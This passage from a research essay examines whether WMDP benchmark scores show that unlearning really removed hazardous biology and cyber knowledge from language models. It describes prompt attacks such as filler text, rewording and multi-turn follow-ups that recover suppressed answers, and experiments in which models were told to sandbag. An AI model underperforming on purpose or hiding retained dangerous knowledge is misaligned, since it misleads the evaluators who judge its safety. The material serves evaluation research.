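In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers to contain false biology, then added these versions to the training data. The false documents often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores, although the researchers had expected them to lower the scores further. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the answer options. They didn't test that explanation, but it is hard to see how the models could have learned the right answers from false documents.

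### What a score of exactly 25% suggests

Suppose a developer applies an unlearning method and the model's biology score falls to 25%. A model that never read the documents scores about 40%, so missing knowledge can explain only part of the fall. The most likely explanation for the rest is that the treatment also disrupted the model's ability to answer questions on the topic. This is an inference, because none of these papers compared an unlearned model with an otherwise identical one that never read the documents.

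It probably applies to the RMU results as well. The treated models scored 30.7% to 34.0% on biology, above chance but well below 40%. All three were better at multiple-choice exams than the *Deep Ignorance* models, scoring 57% or more on MMLU after treatment. Versions of them that had never learned the material would probably gain at least as much from the answer options, but nobody has trained such versions.

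The filtered models may still have learned some of the material. The list of terms caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but a web page can mention a fact in passing without using two of the listed terms. If a lot of knowledge got past the filter, a model that had never learned the material would score below 40%.

The cloze results are evidence against the idea that the strongly filtered model's above-chance score on the robust questions reflects the same sort of knowledge as the unfiltered model's. The strongly filtered model scored 24.44% on the cloze questions, which is within sampling error (about 2.6 points either way) of the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored 36.34%. A rough check is possible with the scores that the paper reports together for both subsets. The unfiltered model was 18 points above chance on the robust questions and 11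 points above on cloze, so its advantage shrank to about six tenths. The strongly filtered model was 10 points above chance on the robust questions. If its advantage had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have scored about 31% on cloze, nearly 7 points more than it did.

The check is crude because the two subsets contain different questions, and because a vague memory might help a model rule out options without making the right text more probable. But a developer wants the model to keep its vague memory of general biology, which raises the floor just as a shortcut does. The floor would be lower only if some of the score came from forbidden facts that got past the filter. The longest-option rule also scores in the forties without using any facts, although an ignorant model might not follow it.

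Another objection is that RMU and circuit breaking scramble the model's processing of text on the forbidden topic, including the answer options. A model that can't make sense of the options can't tell which is the most plausible, and perhaps can't even tell which is the longest. It would lose these shortcuts, and its score would fall towards 25% whether or not the facts were still in its weights. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit-broken models did score lower than filtered ones on the robust questions, though they scored higher on the cloze questions.

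This objection is probably right, but it supports the inference, since scrambling of this kind itself disturbs the model's ability to answer. Scrambling can also accompany a real loss of facts, so a chance score isn't evidence that the facts survived either.

### Harmless questions and facts from elsewhere

Even without shortcuts, a perfectly unlearned model should beat 25%, because some of WMDP's questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar had people read a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. These included questions about which command changes a file's permissions and how to compress files. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge would still answer these as well as before.

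Their model, Gemma 2 9B, began with an accuracy of 58% on the cybersecurity questions. If it guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and keeps its 58% on the 20 harmless ones, its expected score is

$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx0.30$$

The harmless questions are also among the easier ones. If the model gets all 20 right, the figure rises to 37%, which matches its score after Easley and Farquhar applied their own unlearning method. They treated 30% to 37% as the target range. The sample is small, so the 30% figure could reasonably be anywhere from 28% to 32%, and other readers might classify different questions as harmless.

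By this standard, RMU's cybersecurity results look less suspicious than its biology results. The same calculation, applied to each model's original accuracy, gives floors of 28.0% for Zephyr-7B, 28.9% for Yi-34B and 29.2% for Mixtral-8x7B. After RMU, the models scored 28.2%, 29.0% and 30.8%. These scores are close to the floors, but the calculation assumes that the dangerous questions contain no shortcuts and that the harmless ones are no easier than the dangerous ones. If either assumption is wrong, the floor should be higher.

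The forget set also doesn't fully match what the questions test. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched the forget set for words of seven or more characters from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

Many of the matches were coincidental. Hu and colleagues inspected the first five cybersecurity matches and found only one document with information relevant to its question. In another match, the shared word was "address", which meant a network address in the document and a memory location in the question. One question required working out what a short program would print, a skill that can't be learned from any document in the forget set.

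From these five, they estimated that the forget set teaches the answers to about 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five cases are too few for such a precise estimate. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 70%, so the share of all questions could be anywhere from near zero to a third. The word search may also have missed answers made up of short words and numbers, which are common in computing. Still, a good part of the cybersecurity test seems to cover things the model learned elsewhere.

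A method that removed only the knowledge in the forget set would therefore leave most of the cybersecurity score intact. Hu and colleagues' method aims to do roughly that, and it lowered the score by only about 3 to 5 points before general ability began to suffer. They attribute RMU's much larger drop to disruption of the whole domain, including questions that the forget set never covered. A developer who wants a model to be useless for hacking may welcome that, but the drop then measures how widely the method disrupted the model's performance on the subject, not how many facts it removed.

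## Can a model score at chance because of how it picks letters?

A model that answers D to every question will score 25% on a four-option test if the right answers fall evenly across the letters, whether it knows everything on the test or nothing. A model that stops producing letters whenever it reads about pathogens can get much the same score without having lost any knowledge, because letter scoring still takes the most probable of the four letters as the answer, even when the model was very unlikely to write any of them.

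### How a letter preference hides an answer

Letter collapse means that a model picks the same letter or position whatever the options say. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, describe a letter preference as an amount added to the log score of whichever option sits beside that letter. A model's score for the letter $\ell$ then has two parts,

$$z_\ell = k_\ell + b_\ell$$

where $k_\ell$ is the support that the model's knowledge gives to the option beside the letter, and $b_\ell$ is the preference for the letter itself. The model answers with the letter that has the highest total.

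A hypothetical model knows every answer on a test, so $k$ is 2 for the right option and 0 for each wrong one. An unlearning method then adds 5 to the score for the letter D and changes nothing else. The table shows the effect on one question whose right answer is A.

| | A (right) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter preference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
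| Average total over the whole test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Total minus average | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The model answers D because 5 is greater than 2, and it also answers D on all the other questions. It appears confident, since these totals give D a probability of about 94%. It scores 25% because it is right whenever the answer is D and wrong otherwise.

The last two rows of the table correct for the letter preference by subtracting each letter's average. Each letter holds the right option on a quarter of the questions, so knowledge adds an average of 0.5 to every letter, and the averages differ only because of the letter preference. After the subtraction, A leads again by 2. The same subtraction works on every question and returns the score to 100%, without using the answer key. If the right answers are unevenly distributed among the letters, knowledge also affects the differences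 between the averages, but asking each question with its options rotated through all four positions prevents this.

A model that knows nothing can produce the same results before the correction. Its $k$ is 0 for every option, so even a tiny preference for D decides every answer. It also scores 25% overall, with 100% on questions where D is right and 0% on the rest. Letter collapse is therefore no evidence that the knowledge survived, and ignorance may make collapse more likely, because the model has no knowledge to outweigh a small preference. The two models differ only after the subtraction, which leaves the ignorant one with no preference among the options.

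In a real model the right option would lead by more on some questions than on others, and a preference for D would override only the smaller leads. Suppose the model still knows every answer, and its lead is large enough to beat the preference on a share $h$ of the questions where D is wrong. Its accuracy is then

$$a=\frac{1}{4}+\frac{3}{4}h$$

which is the guessing formula again, with $h$ in place of the share of known answers. Zephyr-7B's 31.2% on biology after RMU corresponds to 8.3% under either interpretation. It could mean that the model knows 8.3% of the answers, or that it knows all of them and a letter preference overrides the rest. The linear probes that Li and colleagues ran count against anything so extreme, since a clear lead for the right option should have shown up in the activations. But the score itself can't decide between the two.

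### What is known about unlearned models' letters

Few unlearning papers report which letters their models chose. Farrell and colleagues report that Gemma 2B answered A on 25% of questions before they applied RMU and on 62% afterward.

Choosing A 62% of the time is far outside what evenly distributed guesses would produce. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, a model that guessed evenly would choose A about 318 times, give or take 30, while 62% would be 789 times. If the treated model's choices did not depend on what the options said, it would be right on 62% of the questions where A is the answer and on about 13% of the others, for an average of 25%. So RMU introduced a strong letter preference in at least one small model. The paper gives no score corrected for that preference, so it is unclear whether the model still had the knowledge and the preference kept it from showing in the score,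 or the model had lost the knowledge and chose A by default.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth option, E, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions and counted Zephyr-7B's choices. They scored the text of each option instead of its letter.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% | 21.5% | 12.4% |
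| After RMU | 9.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 62.5% |
| After NPO | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 94.2% |

The RMU model divided its remaining choices almost evenly among A to D, but this is only weak evidence against letter collapse. This kind of scoring compares the wording of the options, so a preference for the letter token A has little chance to appear. The same model might still favor one letter under the letter scoring that produces most published WMDP results.

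Reisizadeh and colleagues took the 94.2% as confirmation that the NPO model tends to avoid the four real options. But NPO makes text from the forget set less probable, and E is the only option that doesn't contain technical biology. The model may therefore have chosen E in part because the other four options had become improbable, and the count can't show whether it has lost the answer.

Another of their results is more suggestive. They had the models answer each question many times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts was right. A model that guessed afresh each time would succeed on

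$$1-\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{k}$$

of the questions, which is 99% for 16 attempts. The NPO model stayed at 26% for every number of attempts up to 128, and for every setting of the randomness. It was therefore not guessing in the ordinary sense, because its result on a given question hardly ever changed. Reisizadeh and colleagues blame overly aggressive forgetting that disrupted answer selection. A model stuck on one letter would behave like this, but so would a model with a fixed wrong answer to each question, or software that fell back on a default letter when it couldn't read the output. A count of the letters under ordinary scoring would help to tell these apart.

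*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) gives an example in which RMU and NPO both changed a model's answer from B, which was correct, to D. The paper offers this example only as an illustration, and a single question can't show whether a model prefers a particular letter.

Some methods produce a chance score by design. *ICCU* (2026) puts instructions in the prompt. For questions that might belong to a forbidden topic, the model sees a set of rules and a fifth option to select if the question matches one of them. The scoring procedure then drives expected accuracy on those questions towards 25%, which the paper describes as the desired outcome. A score of 25% from this procedure shows that the model recognised the topic, but not whether it knew the answers.

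### When the answer isn't a letter

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) checked whether unlearned models were answering in the required form. They counted an answer as valid only if the model's next token was exactly A, B, C or D, so responses such as refusals, explanations and gibberish were invalid.

The original Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% on the biology questions. After RMU, averaged over several rewordings of the questions, only about 40% of its answers were valid, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues credited the invalid answers with the guessing rate, which gives

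$$0.40\times0.40+0.60\times0.25=0.31$$

The score of about 31% is thus an average of two different groups of questions. With the original wording, 36.9% of the answers were valid, and the model's score depended heavily on how the invalid answers were handled. The third row below is calculated from the inputs to the other rows, and the remaining figures are from the paper.

| Treatment of invalid answers | Accuracy after RMU |
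|---|---|
| Leave them out | 38.7% |
| Use the most probable of the four letters | 30.2% |
| Credit them with 25% | 30.1% |
| Count them as wrong | 14.3% |

Readers might conclude that the model was deliberately avoiding the right answers if they saw only the 14.3%, or that RMU had worked rather badly if they saw only the 38.7%.

The RMU model had trouble with the answer format mostly on the target subject. On 100 general questions from MMLU, 95% of its answers were valid. RMU may therefore have impaired only the model's ability to answer questions on that subject, which a good MMLU score can't reveal.

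#### Does the format hide knowledge?

Jang and colleagues concluded that unlearned models are unlikely to be hiding knowledge through the format of their answers, because accuracy from written letters and accuracy from letter scoring were closely related. This argument is better than it first appears, but the comparison is informative only for invalid answers. When a model's most probable token is a letter, both methods record that letter, so they have to agree on the valid answers.

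On those questions, of which there were about 800, letter scoring was right 25.2% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. If a refusal or a stray symbol had only kept the model from giving the right letter first, that letter should still have scored above the other three, but it did so no more often than chance. Rewording the questions made little difference, with results between 24.1% and 27.2%.

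That is good evidence against the possibility that bad formatting was merely hiding correct answers. It is weaker evidence against letter collapse, which would also produce 25% on these questions. The paper's tables don't include letter counts, so we can't tell from them whether one letter dominated. Elsewhere in the paper, Jang and colleagues took the 40% accuracy on valid answers as support for a different view, that unlearning may mainly suppress knowledge at the output. They credit this view to Doshi and Stickland.

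But the 40% doesn't show that the model would have done equally well on the other questions if it had answered them properly. The questions with valid answers may be easier. They may also be the ones least like the text RMU targets, in which case weak disruption would explain both why the model kept to the format and why it got more of them right. Scoring the original Zephyr-7B separately on the same two groups of questions would help test the first explanation. If it also did much better on the valid group, those questions were easier to begin with.

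The 40% doesn't have to come from hazardous knowledge either, since O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored about the same on the whole biology test. That was a different model, so the comparison is rough.

Results were different for Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), another unlearning method. About 90% of the treated Zephyr-7B's answers were valid, yet its accuracy was still near 30%, so bad formatting can't explain much of the low score. Valid answers don't establish that the knowledge is gone, however, since the same model did much better when the researchers put unrelated text before the questions.

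### Two experiments with instructed underperformance

Two studies from April 2026 measured letter choices much more thoroughly, but in models that had not undergone unlearning. The models still had all their knowledge, and the researcher told them to do badly. The results therefore show how favoring certain answer positions affects a score, but not that RMU or any other unlearning method has the same effect.

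In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) borrowed an idea from clinical tests for faked impairment. Someone who can't remember the answers to a forced-choice test should score at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know the answers well enough to avoid them. Cacioli gave three small models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and told them to underperform.

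None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% chance rate. The instruction to do badly had little effect on two of the models. The third, Llama-3-8B, got worse, and its answers clustered in the middle of the list, with 31.8% on E and 26.1% on F. On physics questions where E was right, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 points.

The options always appeared in the same order, so their content might have caused the bunching. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tested this by rotating the options on the same 2,000 questions. Llama-3-8B chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it, although E now labelled a different option. The table gives its accuracy with the rotated options for each position of the correct answer.

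| Position of the right answer | Accuracy when told to underperform |
|---|---|
| A | 4.3% |
| E | 72.1% |
| F | 33.3% |
| G | 34.0% |

Without the instruction, the model scored 38.0% overall. With it, the score fell to 21.7% in the original order. The model had become much better at questions with the answer at E, but an evaluator who saw only the total would think it had become uniformly worse.

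The model's choices depended partly on content. It was right on 72.1% of the questions where E was the answer, while a model that ignored the options and chose E half the time would be right on half of them. Its overall score of 21.7% was also about twice the 10% expected by chance with ten options. The planned test of individual questions was also ambiguous. Cacioli had expected the model to choose the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation, but it did so on only 37.3%. Many of its other answers moved between E, F and G, so the totals for each position stayed almost the same while the answers to particular questions changed.

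These experiments can't separate a bias toward the letter E from a bias toward the fifth position, because E always labelled the fifth option. Ovcharov found that position mattered more than the letter token on his Ukrainian law questions. The difference hardly matters for a WMDP score, since the letters always appear in the same order, but it would matter to anyone hoping to fix the problem by relabelling the options.

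### How to check for letter collapse

The easiest check is to count how often the model gives each letter before and after unlearning, using results the software already has. A jump like the one in Gemma 2B, from 25% to 62%, is a clear sign that the score may not be measuring knowledge. An even count doesn't rule out the problem, because letter preferences that differ from question to question can cancel out in the total.

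A better check is to put the right answer in each position in turn and record the accuracy for each position. If the model ignores content, its accuracy at each letter equals the rate at which it picks that letter anyway. Accuracy above that rate at several letters means the content of the options has some influence on the choice. Ovcharov used this design and pointed out that a pure position preference, however lopsided, averages exactly 25% across the four positions, so any average above 25% must come from the content.

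The position of the right answer also affects ordinary models' scores. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) moved the right answers on MMLU into the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%, even though its knowledge was the same.

The most complete check uses all 24 orders of the four options. A flip means the model chooses an option with different text when the order changes. Here is what different kinds of model would do on one question.

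| Behaviour on the question | Right answers in 24 orders | Does the choice flip? | Letters chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 24 | No | Even |
| Believes one wrong option | 0 | No | Even |
| Guesses at random | About 6, varying by question | Nearly always | Roughly even |
| Always gives the same letter | Exactly 6 | Yes | All one letter |

Farrell and colleagues suggested that a perfectly unlearned model should get at most 6 of the 24 questions right. They noted that a model might meet this target by guessing or by sticking to a new, wrong answer, and were unsure which was preferable. A model can also meet it through letter collapse, where it picks mostly one letter regardless of the question.

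These cases can be hard to separate, as one of their examples shows. Their own method finds features in the model's activations that respond to biology and forces them to large negative values while the model runs. On one question, this moved the model from more than 99% probability on the right letter to more than 99% on a wrong one. Across all 24 orders of the answer choices, the model was right 5 times. Always choosing the same letter would give 6 right answers, which is close, but a mixture of other errors could also explain the result.

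Requiring a correct answer in every order is a sensible way to confirm that the original model knows an answer, but a poor way to look for leftover knowledge after unlearning. The model in the worked example knew every answer, yet it would fail this test on every question. For the treated model, it is better to add up each option's log scores across the different orders and see which option has the highest total.

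Over all four rotations, each option appears once beside each letter, so every option receives the same total preference. In the worked example, the right option totals $4\times2+5=13$ and each wrong option totals 5, so the score returns to 100%.

Using only the original order and its reverse would take less compute, but it wouldn't fully work here. Reversing the order swaps the options at A and D, so each gets the 5 points once, while those at B and C never do. A right option that starts at B or C scores $2\times2=4$, less than the 5 scored by each of the wrong options that start at A and D. A right option that starts at A or D scores $4+5=9$ and is chosen. Accuracy would recover to only 50%, although the model knows everything on the test.

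### How well correction works on real models

Ok and colleagues tested such corrections on 41 open-weight models and 12 multiple-choice tests. They separated two things that a simple count of letters runs together. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes as the options rotate. The skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the letters. If $f$ stands for each letter's share of all the answers and $g$ for its share of the answers on questions that flip, then

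$$\operatorname{std}(f)=\text{flip rate}\times\operatorname{std}(g)$$

where $\operatorname{std}$ is the standard deviation across the letters. The equation holds because a question that doesn't flip contributes one answer to every letter over a full set of rotations, and so can't tilt the totals. A model that always answers D has a flip rate of 100% and the largest possible skew for four options, about 0.43. One that guesses evenly has a flip rate of about 98% and a skew near zero. The flip rate alone would hardly distinguish them.

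They compared two repairs. PriDe, an earlier method, estimates the letter preference from 5% of the questions and removes it from the rest. The other combines the scores from one ordering of the options and its reverse. The table gives averages for tests with at least three options.

| Repair | Accuracy range across positions of the right answer | Questions that flip | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
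| None | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | Almost unchanged | +0.5 points |
| Ordering and reverse | 8.2 points | About a third fewer | +2.8 points |
| PriDe, then ordering and reverse | 5.3 points | Fewer, as above | +2.9 points |

Removing the letter preference greatly narrowed the gap between positions but barely changed how often answers flipped. If a language model simply had one fixed preference, correcting for it exactly would have stopped the flipping, so either real models differ from this simple account or the estimates contain errors. Ok and colleagues don't separate these causes. The preference may change from question to question, which a single average can't capture.

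A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Combining an ordering of the options with its reverse raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but also raised the share of questions the model consistently got wrong by 6.2 points. An evaluator who reported only the gain in consistency would overstate how well the method worked.

Less accurate models also flipped much more often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. A model that has lost its knowledge should therefore flip often, so a high flip rate after unlearning doesn't show that the answering mechanism is broken.

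None of the 41 models had been through unlearning. PriDe's average gain of half a point suggests that letter preferences reduce ordinary models' accuracy only slightly overall, but it isn't evidence about a preference as large as the one Farrell and colleagues saw after RMU. That preference may also appear only when the model reads about the forbidden topic, in which case researchers would have to estimate it from questions on that topic. Jeong and colleagues estimate position preferences from prompts without meaningful content, which avoids contamination by the test questions. But such prompts probably wouldn't trigger the effect of RMU, so the estimate would miss the preference that unlearning had introduced.

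If a corrected biology score rises from 25% to 60%, the model almost certainly still has much of the knowledge, so the original score was misleading. A rise to 40% is harder to interpret because cues in the wording, which remain when the options are reordered, could account for it. If the score stays at 25%, a simple letter preference was not hiding the answers, but the model might still have knowledge that it can't connect to the options.

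## Does the drop survive a change in the form of the question?

A model trained to get exam questions about bread wrong could still explain fermentation well when asked. This is format-specific suppression, in which training teaches a model to fail on one kind of prompt without removing the underlying knowledge. Correcting for letter preferences can't rule this out, because the corrected test is still an exam. The direct check is to ask for the same facts in another form and see whether the score stays low.

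### Learning the format instead of the subject

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, gave an early warning that unlearning can depend on the format of the prompt. Their method makes undesirable answers in a forget set less likely and uses a retain set of ordinary text to preserve the model's other behaviour. If the forget set consists of questions and answers while the retain set is book text, the model can learn to react to the format alone, in which case it "does not truly unlearn the concept". They therefore put both sets in the same format. They observed the problem in experiments with a small model but did not measure it.

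RMU is less exposed to this problem than some other methods, because neither its forget set nor its retain set contains exam questions. *EvoMU* (2026) uses the WMDP biology questions as its forget set and measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP biology questions in the same format. A model could do well on that measure by learning to give wrong letters when it sees an exam question about viruses. *EvoMU* also reports one minus accuracy as its forgetting score, so a model gets the best score by answering every question wrong, which it could hardly do without knowing the answers.

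*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that error rates were high on the questions used for unlearning but dropped sharply on a separate set of equivalent questions worded differently, as one would expect from training on test questions. The effect was stronger on true-or-false items than on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank items.

Even the line that introduces a test can matter. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examined an early version of Liu and colleagues' method, which uses a classifier to detect prompts on forbidden topics and adds noise to them. The evaluation software starts each prompt with a line naming the subject. The classifier had learned to look for the word "college", which appeared in the names of many harmless subjects but not in those of the WMDP subjects. With the line deleted, the classifier was right only 37% of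 the time, worse than a coin toss.

### Four ways of asking for the same fact

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, built a benchmark called ORT to measure how far forgetting carries over from one form of question to another. The facts concern 200 famous people, such as the year in which Stephen King was born, so the results may not transfer to hazardous knowledge. ORT has four kinds of task:

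- a plain question, which the model answers in words
- a sentence with a blank to fill
- a multiple-choice version of the fill-in task, which the model answers with a letter
- a question that the model must answer one character at a time

The character task matters because a model normally produces a common word as a single token. Spelling the word out uses different tokens, which training never made less likely.

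Ye and colleagues tested four existing methods. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on text about the person, making that text less likely, and NPO is a gentler version. Rejection tuning trains the model to refuse to answer questions about the person. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains it to prefer a refusal to its original answer. The table shows how much each method lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama 3 8B, relative to the untreated model. The last row shows ROCR, the researchers' own method, which edits one layer so that the model processes a person's name as if it were somebody else's.

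| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| NPO | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 17.3% |
| Rejection tuning | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| ROCR | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 28.7% |

Rejection tuning looks like the best of the four older methods when the test uses only plain questions, but it barely changed the multiple-choice answers. It also lowered the probability of right answers by 48.1% on plain questions that the model was supposed to keep answering. So the model had mostly learned to refuse questions of a certain form, whoever they were about, which is close to the shortcut that Yao and colleagues described.

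On a second model, Mistral 7B, gradient ascent and NPO lowered the figure for plain questions by 42.5% and 53.1%, but the multiple-choice figure by only 3.0% and 3.5%. They lowered the figure for spelled-out answers by 54.8% and 79.5%. Most of that drop was a general loss of the ability to spell things out, because the figure also fell by 41.5% and 71.6% for spelled-out answers that the model was meant to keep.

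The multiple-choice column somewhat exaggerates the contrast between formats because it isn't corrected for guessing. If the questions have four options, guessing alone would score about 25%. Gradient ascent lowered the part of Llama 3's score above 25% from 46.5 points to 32.2, a drop of about 31%, compared with 20% before the correction. The corrected drops for the other methods are about 30% for NPO, 9% for rejection tuning and 38% for ROCR. The correction reduces the gap between formats but doesn't eliminate it.

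These results are the opposite of what the worry about WMDP would predict. Multiple choice was one of the formats in which the famous people's details survived best, so it seems to be a fairly demanding test for methods trained on ordinary text or written answers. It is a much easier test for a method trained on multiple-choice questions. ORT did not include RMU, so it doesn't show which case RMU resembles.

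A good MMLU score doesn't rule out damage to the model either. Rejection tuning and DPO barely changed MMLU accuracy but clearly lowered results on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

### Rewording the WMDP questions

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, were among the first to reword WMDP questions for unlearned models. They tested RMU and Yao and colleagues' LLMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. They put five solved exam questions from another subject before the real one, rephrased the question in several ways, or translated it. The largest gain in accuracy they reported, 1750%, was a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity questions, which is still below chance.

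The scores start so low because Doshi and Stickland counted a missing answer as wrong. A rewording can then raise the score just by getting the model to answer with a letter. Their paper also gives accuracy on only the questions the model answered, so this effect can be separated from an improvement in the answers themselves. Each cell in the table shows the result with the standard wording, then the result with the rewording that raised raw accuracy most. The second and last columns are calculated from the paper's figures, and the last gives each missing answer the 25% expected from guessing.

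| Biology questions | Raw accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered | Missing answers credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 27% → 29% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 68.9% → 33.3% | 37% → 31% |
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 27% → 43% |

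RMU's raw scores doubled, but nearly all of the gain came from the models answering more often. Only Llama with LLMU gives good evidence of recovered knowledge, and its 43% is still far below the 71.0% that Llama scored before unlearning. The choice of models probably made failure to answer more common. Doshi and Stickland took the Zephyr RMU model ready-made, but for the others they looked for training runs that scored below 20%. A model that always gives a letter would rarely score that low, so the rule favoured models that had stopped answering.

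RMU was less robust in another of their experiments, which used it to remove general biology knowledge from Llama, with Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Adding five worked law questions to the prompt raised the credited score from roughly 29% to 40%, compared with 69.6% for the untreated model. RMU's resistance to rewording therefore seems to depend on the model and the forget set.

Jang and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with eight methods and more rewordings. They translated the questions, turned them into conversations and poems, removed technical terms, and put irrelevant filler text in front. The table gives the letter-scoring results, which avoid the problem of missing answers, for the methods with full figures. PB&J and TAR are other unlearning methods, ELM is the Erasure of Language Memory method described earlier, and Jang and colleagues list the circuit-breaking model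 as Representation Rerouting.

| Method and model | Standard wording | Lowest and highest after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr | 30.7% | 26.2% to 34.2% |
| RMU, Llama 3 | 27.7% | 25.3% to 28.3% |
| PB&J, Llama 3 | 32.3% | 30.1% to 35.2% |
| Circuit breaking, Llama 3 | 32.4% | 29.7% to 32.7% |
| TAR, Llama 3 | 27.8% | 27.6% to 31.0% |
| ELM, Zephyr | 30.2% | 28.7% to 55.1% |
| ELM, Mistral | 28.9% | 28.4% to 47.2% |
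| ELM, Llama 3 | 34.5% | 29.0% to 59.2% |

The gains of three or four points mean little, because with 1,273 questions the best of twenty or so rewordings would come out a few points ahead by luck. ELM's gains are far too large to be luck, and they occurred on every model. Its highest scores all came from the same kind of irrelevant filler. When Jang and colleagues scored the answer letter that the Zephyr model wrote, its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 66.5% before unlearning. So one change unrelated to biology restored about three quarters of the accuracy that ELM had removed.

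With the filler in place, a linear probe could also recover the correct answers from ELM's activations. This suggests that the filler prevented the suppression from starting, rather than just revealing an answer already present at the output. A failed probe on ordinarily worded questions is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

Jang and colleagues did not count every stable score as a success. The drop in scores also survived rewording for TAR and three of the other methods, but those models did worse than their originals on a 100-question version of MMLU. A model that has become worse at everything will score low on reworded questions even if the method did not specifically remove hazardous knowledge. The models treated with RMU, PB&J and circuit breaking kept most of their general ability.

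The translations are weak evidence of robustness, since a small model trained mainly on English would lose accuracy in many languages anyway. All of these rewordings also kept the four options and asked for a letter, so they tested whether suppression depends on a question's wording but left the effect of the multiple-choice format untested.

### Asking a second time

People often question a model's answer in conversation. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) applied gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B, then followed up on each WMDP answer. In one version, they asked the model to reconsider without telling it whether it had been right. In another, they told the model when its answer was wrong and removed that option, leaving three, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time.

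| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Right among the remaining three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untreated | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Zephyr, untreated | 62.8% | 55.3% | 51.4% |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7% | 25.1% | 59.1% |
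| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% | 34.9% |

The second column best reflects ordinary use, because the follow-up contains no information. Llama's score under NPO nearly doubled, while the untreated models got slightly worse after the same follow-up. Removing an option requires the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have, but it is a good way to detect knowledge. The models treated with gradient ascent and NPO chose correctly from the remaining options about 60% to 68% of the time. They beat the untreated models in that column because an untreated model mostly misses questions where it lacks the knowledge, while a suppressed model also misses many where it has the knowledge.

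Letter collapse may explain much of this. Pan and Wang tested twelve variants of gradient ascent and NPO, and three had a first score of exactly 24.90%, which would be an odd coincidence unless all three gave the same letter for nearly every question. Removing that letter would then reveal the knowledge, much as subtracting a letter preference does.

The gradient ascent and NPO models also scored only 23% to 30% on MMLU at the first attempt, against 55% to 57% for the untreated models. They had become bad at multiple-choice questions on any subject, so their chance-level scores on WMDP were not evidence that they had lost biology knowledge in particular. The RMU models still scored 54% and 55% on MMLU.

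RMU models recovered few correct answers under either kind of follow-up. Pan and Wang suspect that the models are rigid, because the treated Llama changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, while the untreated model changed nearly all of its own. Rigidity can't be the whole explanation, because RMU models still did hardly better than guessing when their first answer was removed and they had to choose another.

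### One hazardous term in a harmless question

Some of the best evidence about RMU comes from questions unrelated to weapons. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a term that appears often in RMU's forget set. A question about scar tissue, for example, might include the virus as one of its four answers. They left out questions containing "except" or "not", where the virus might have been a reasonable choice.

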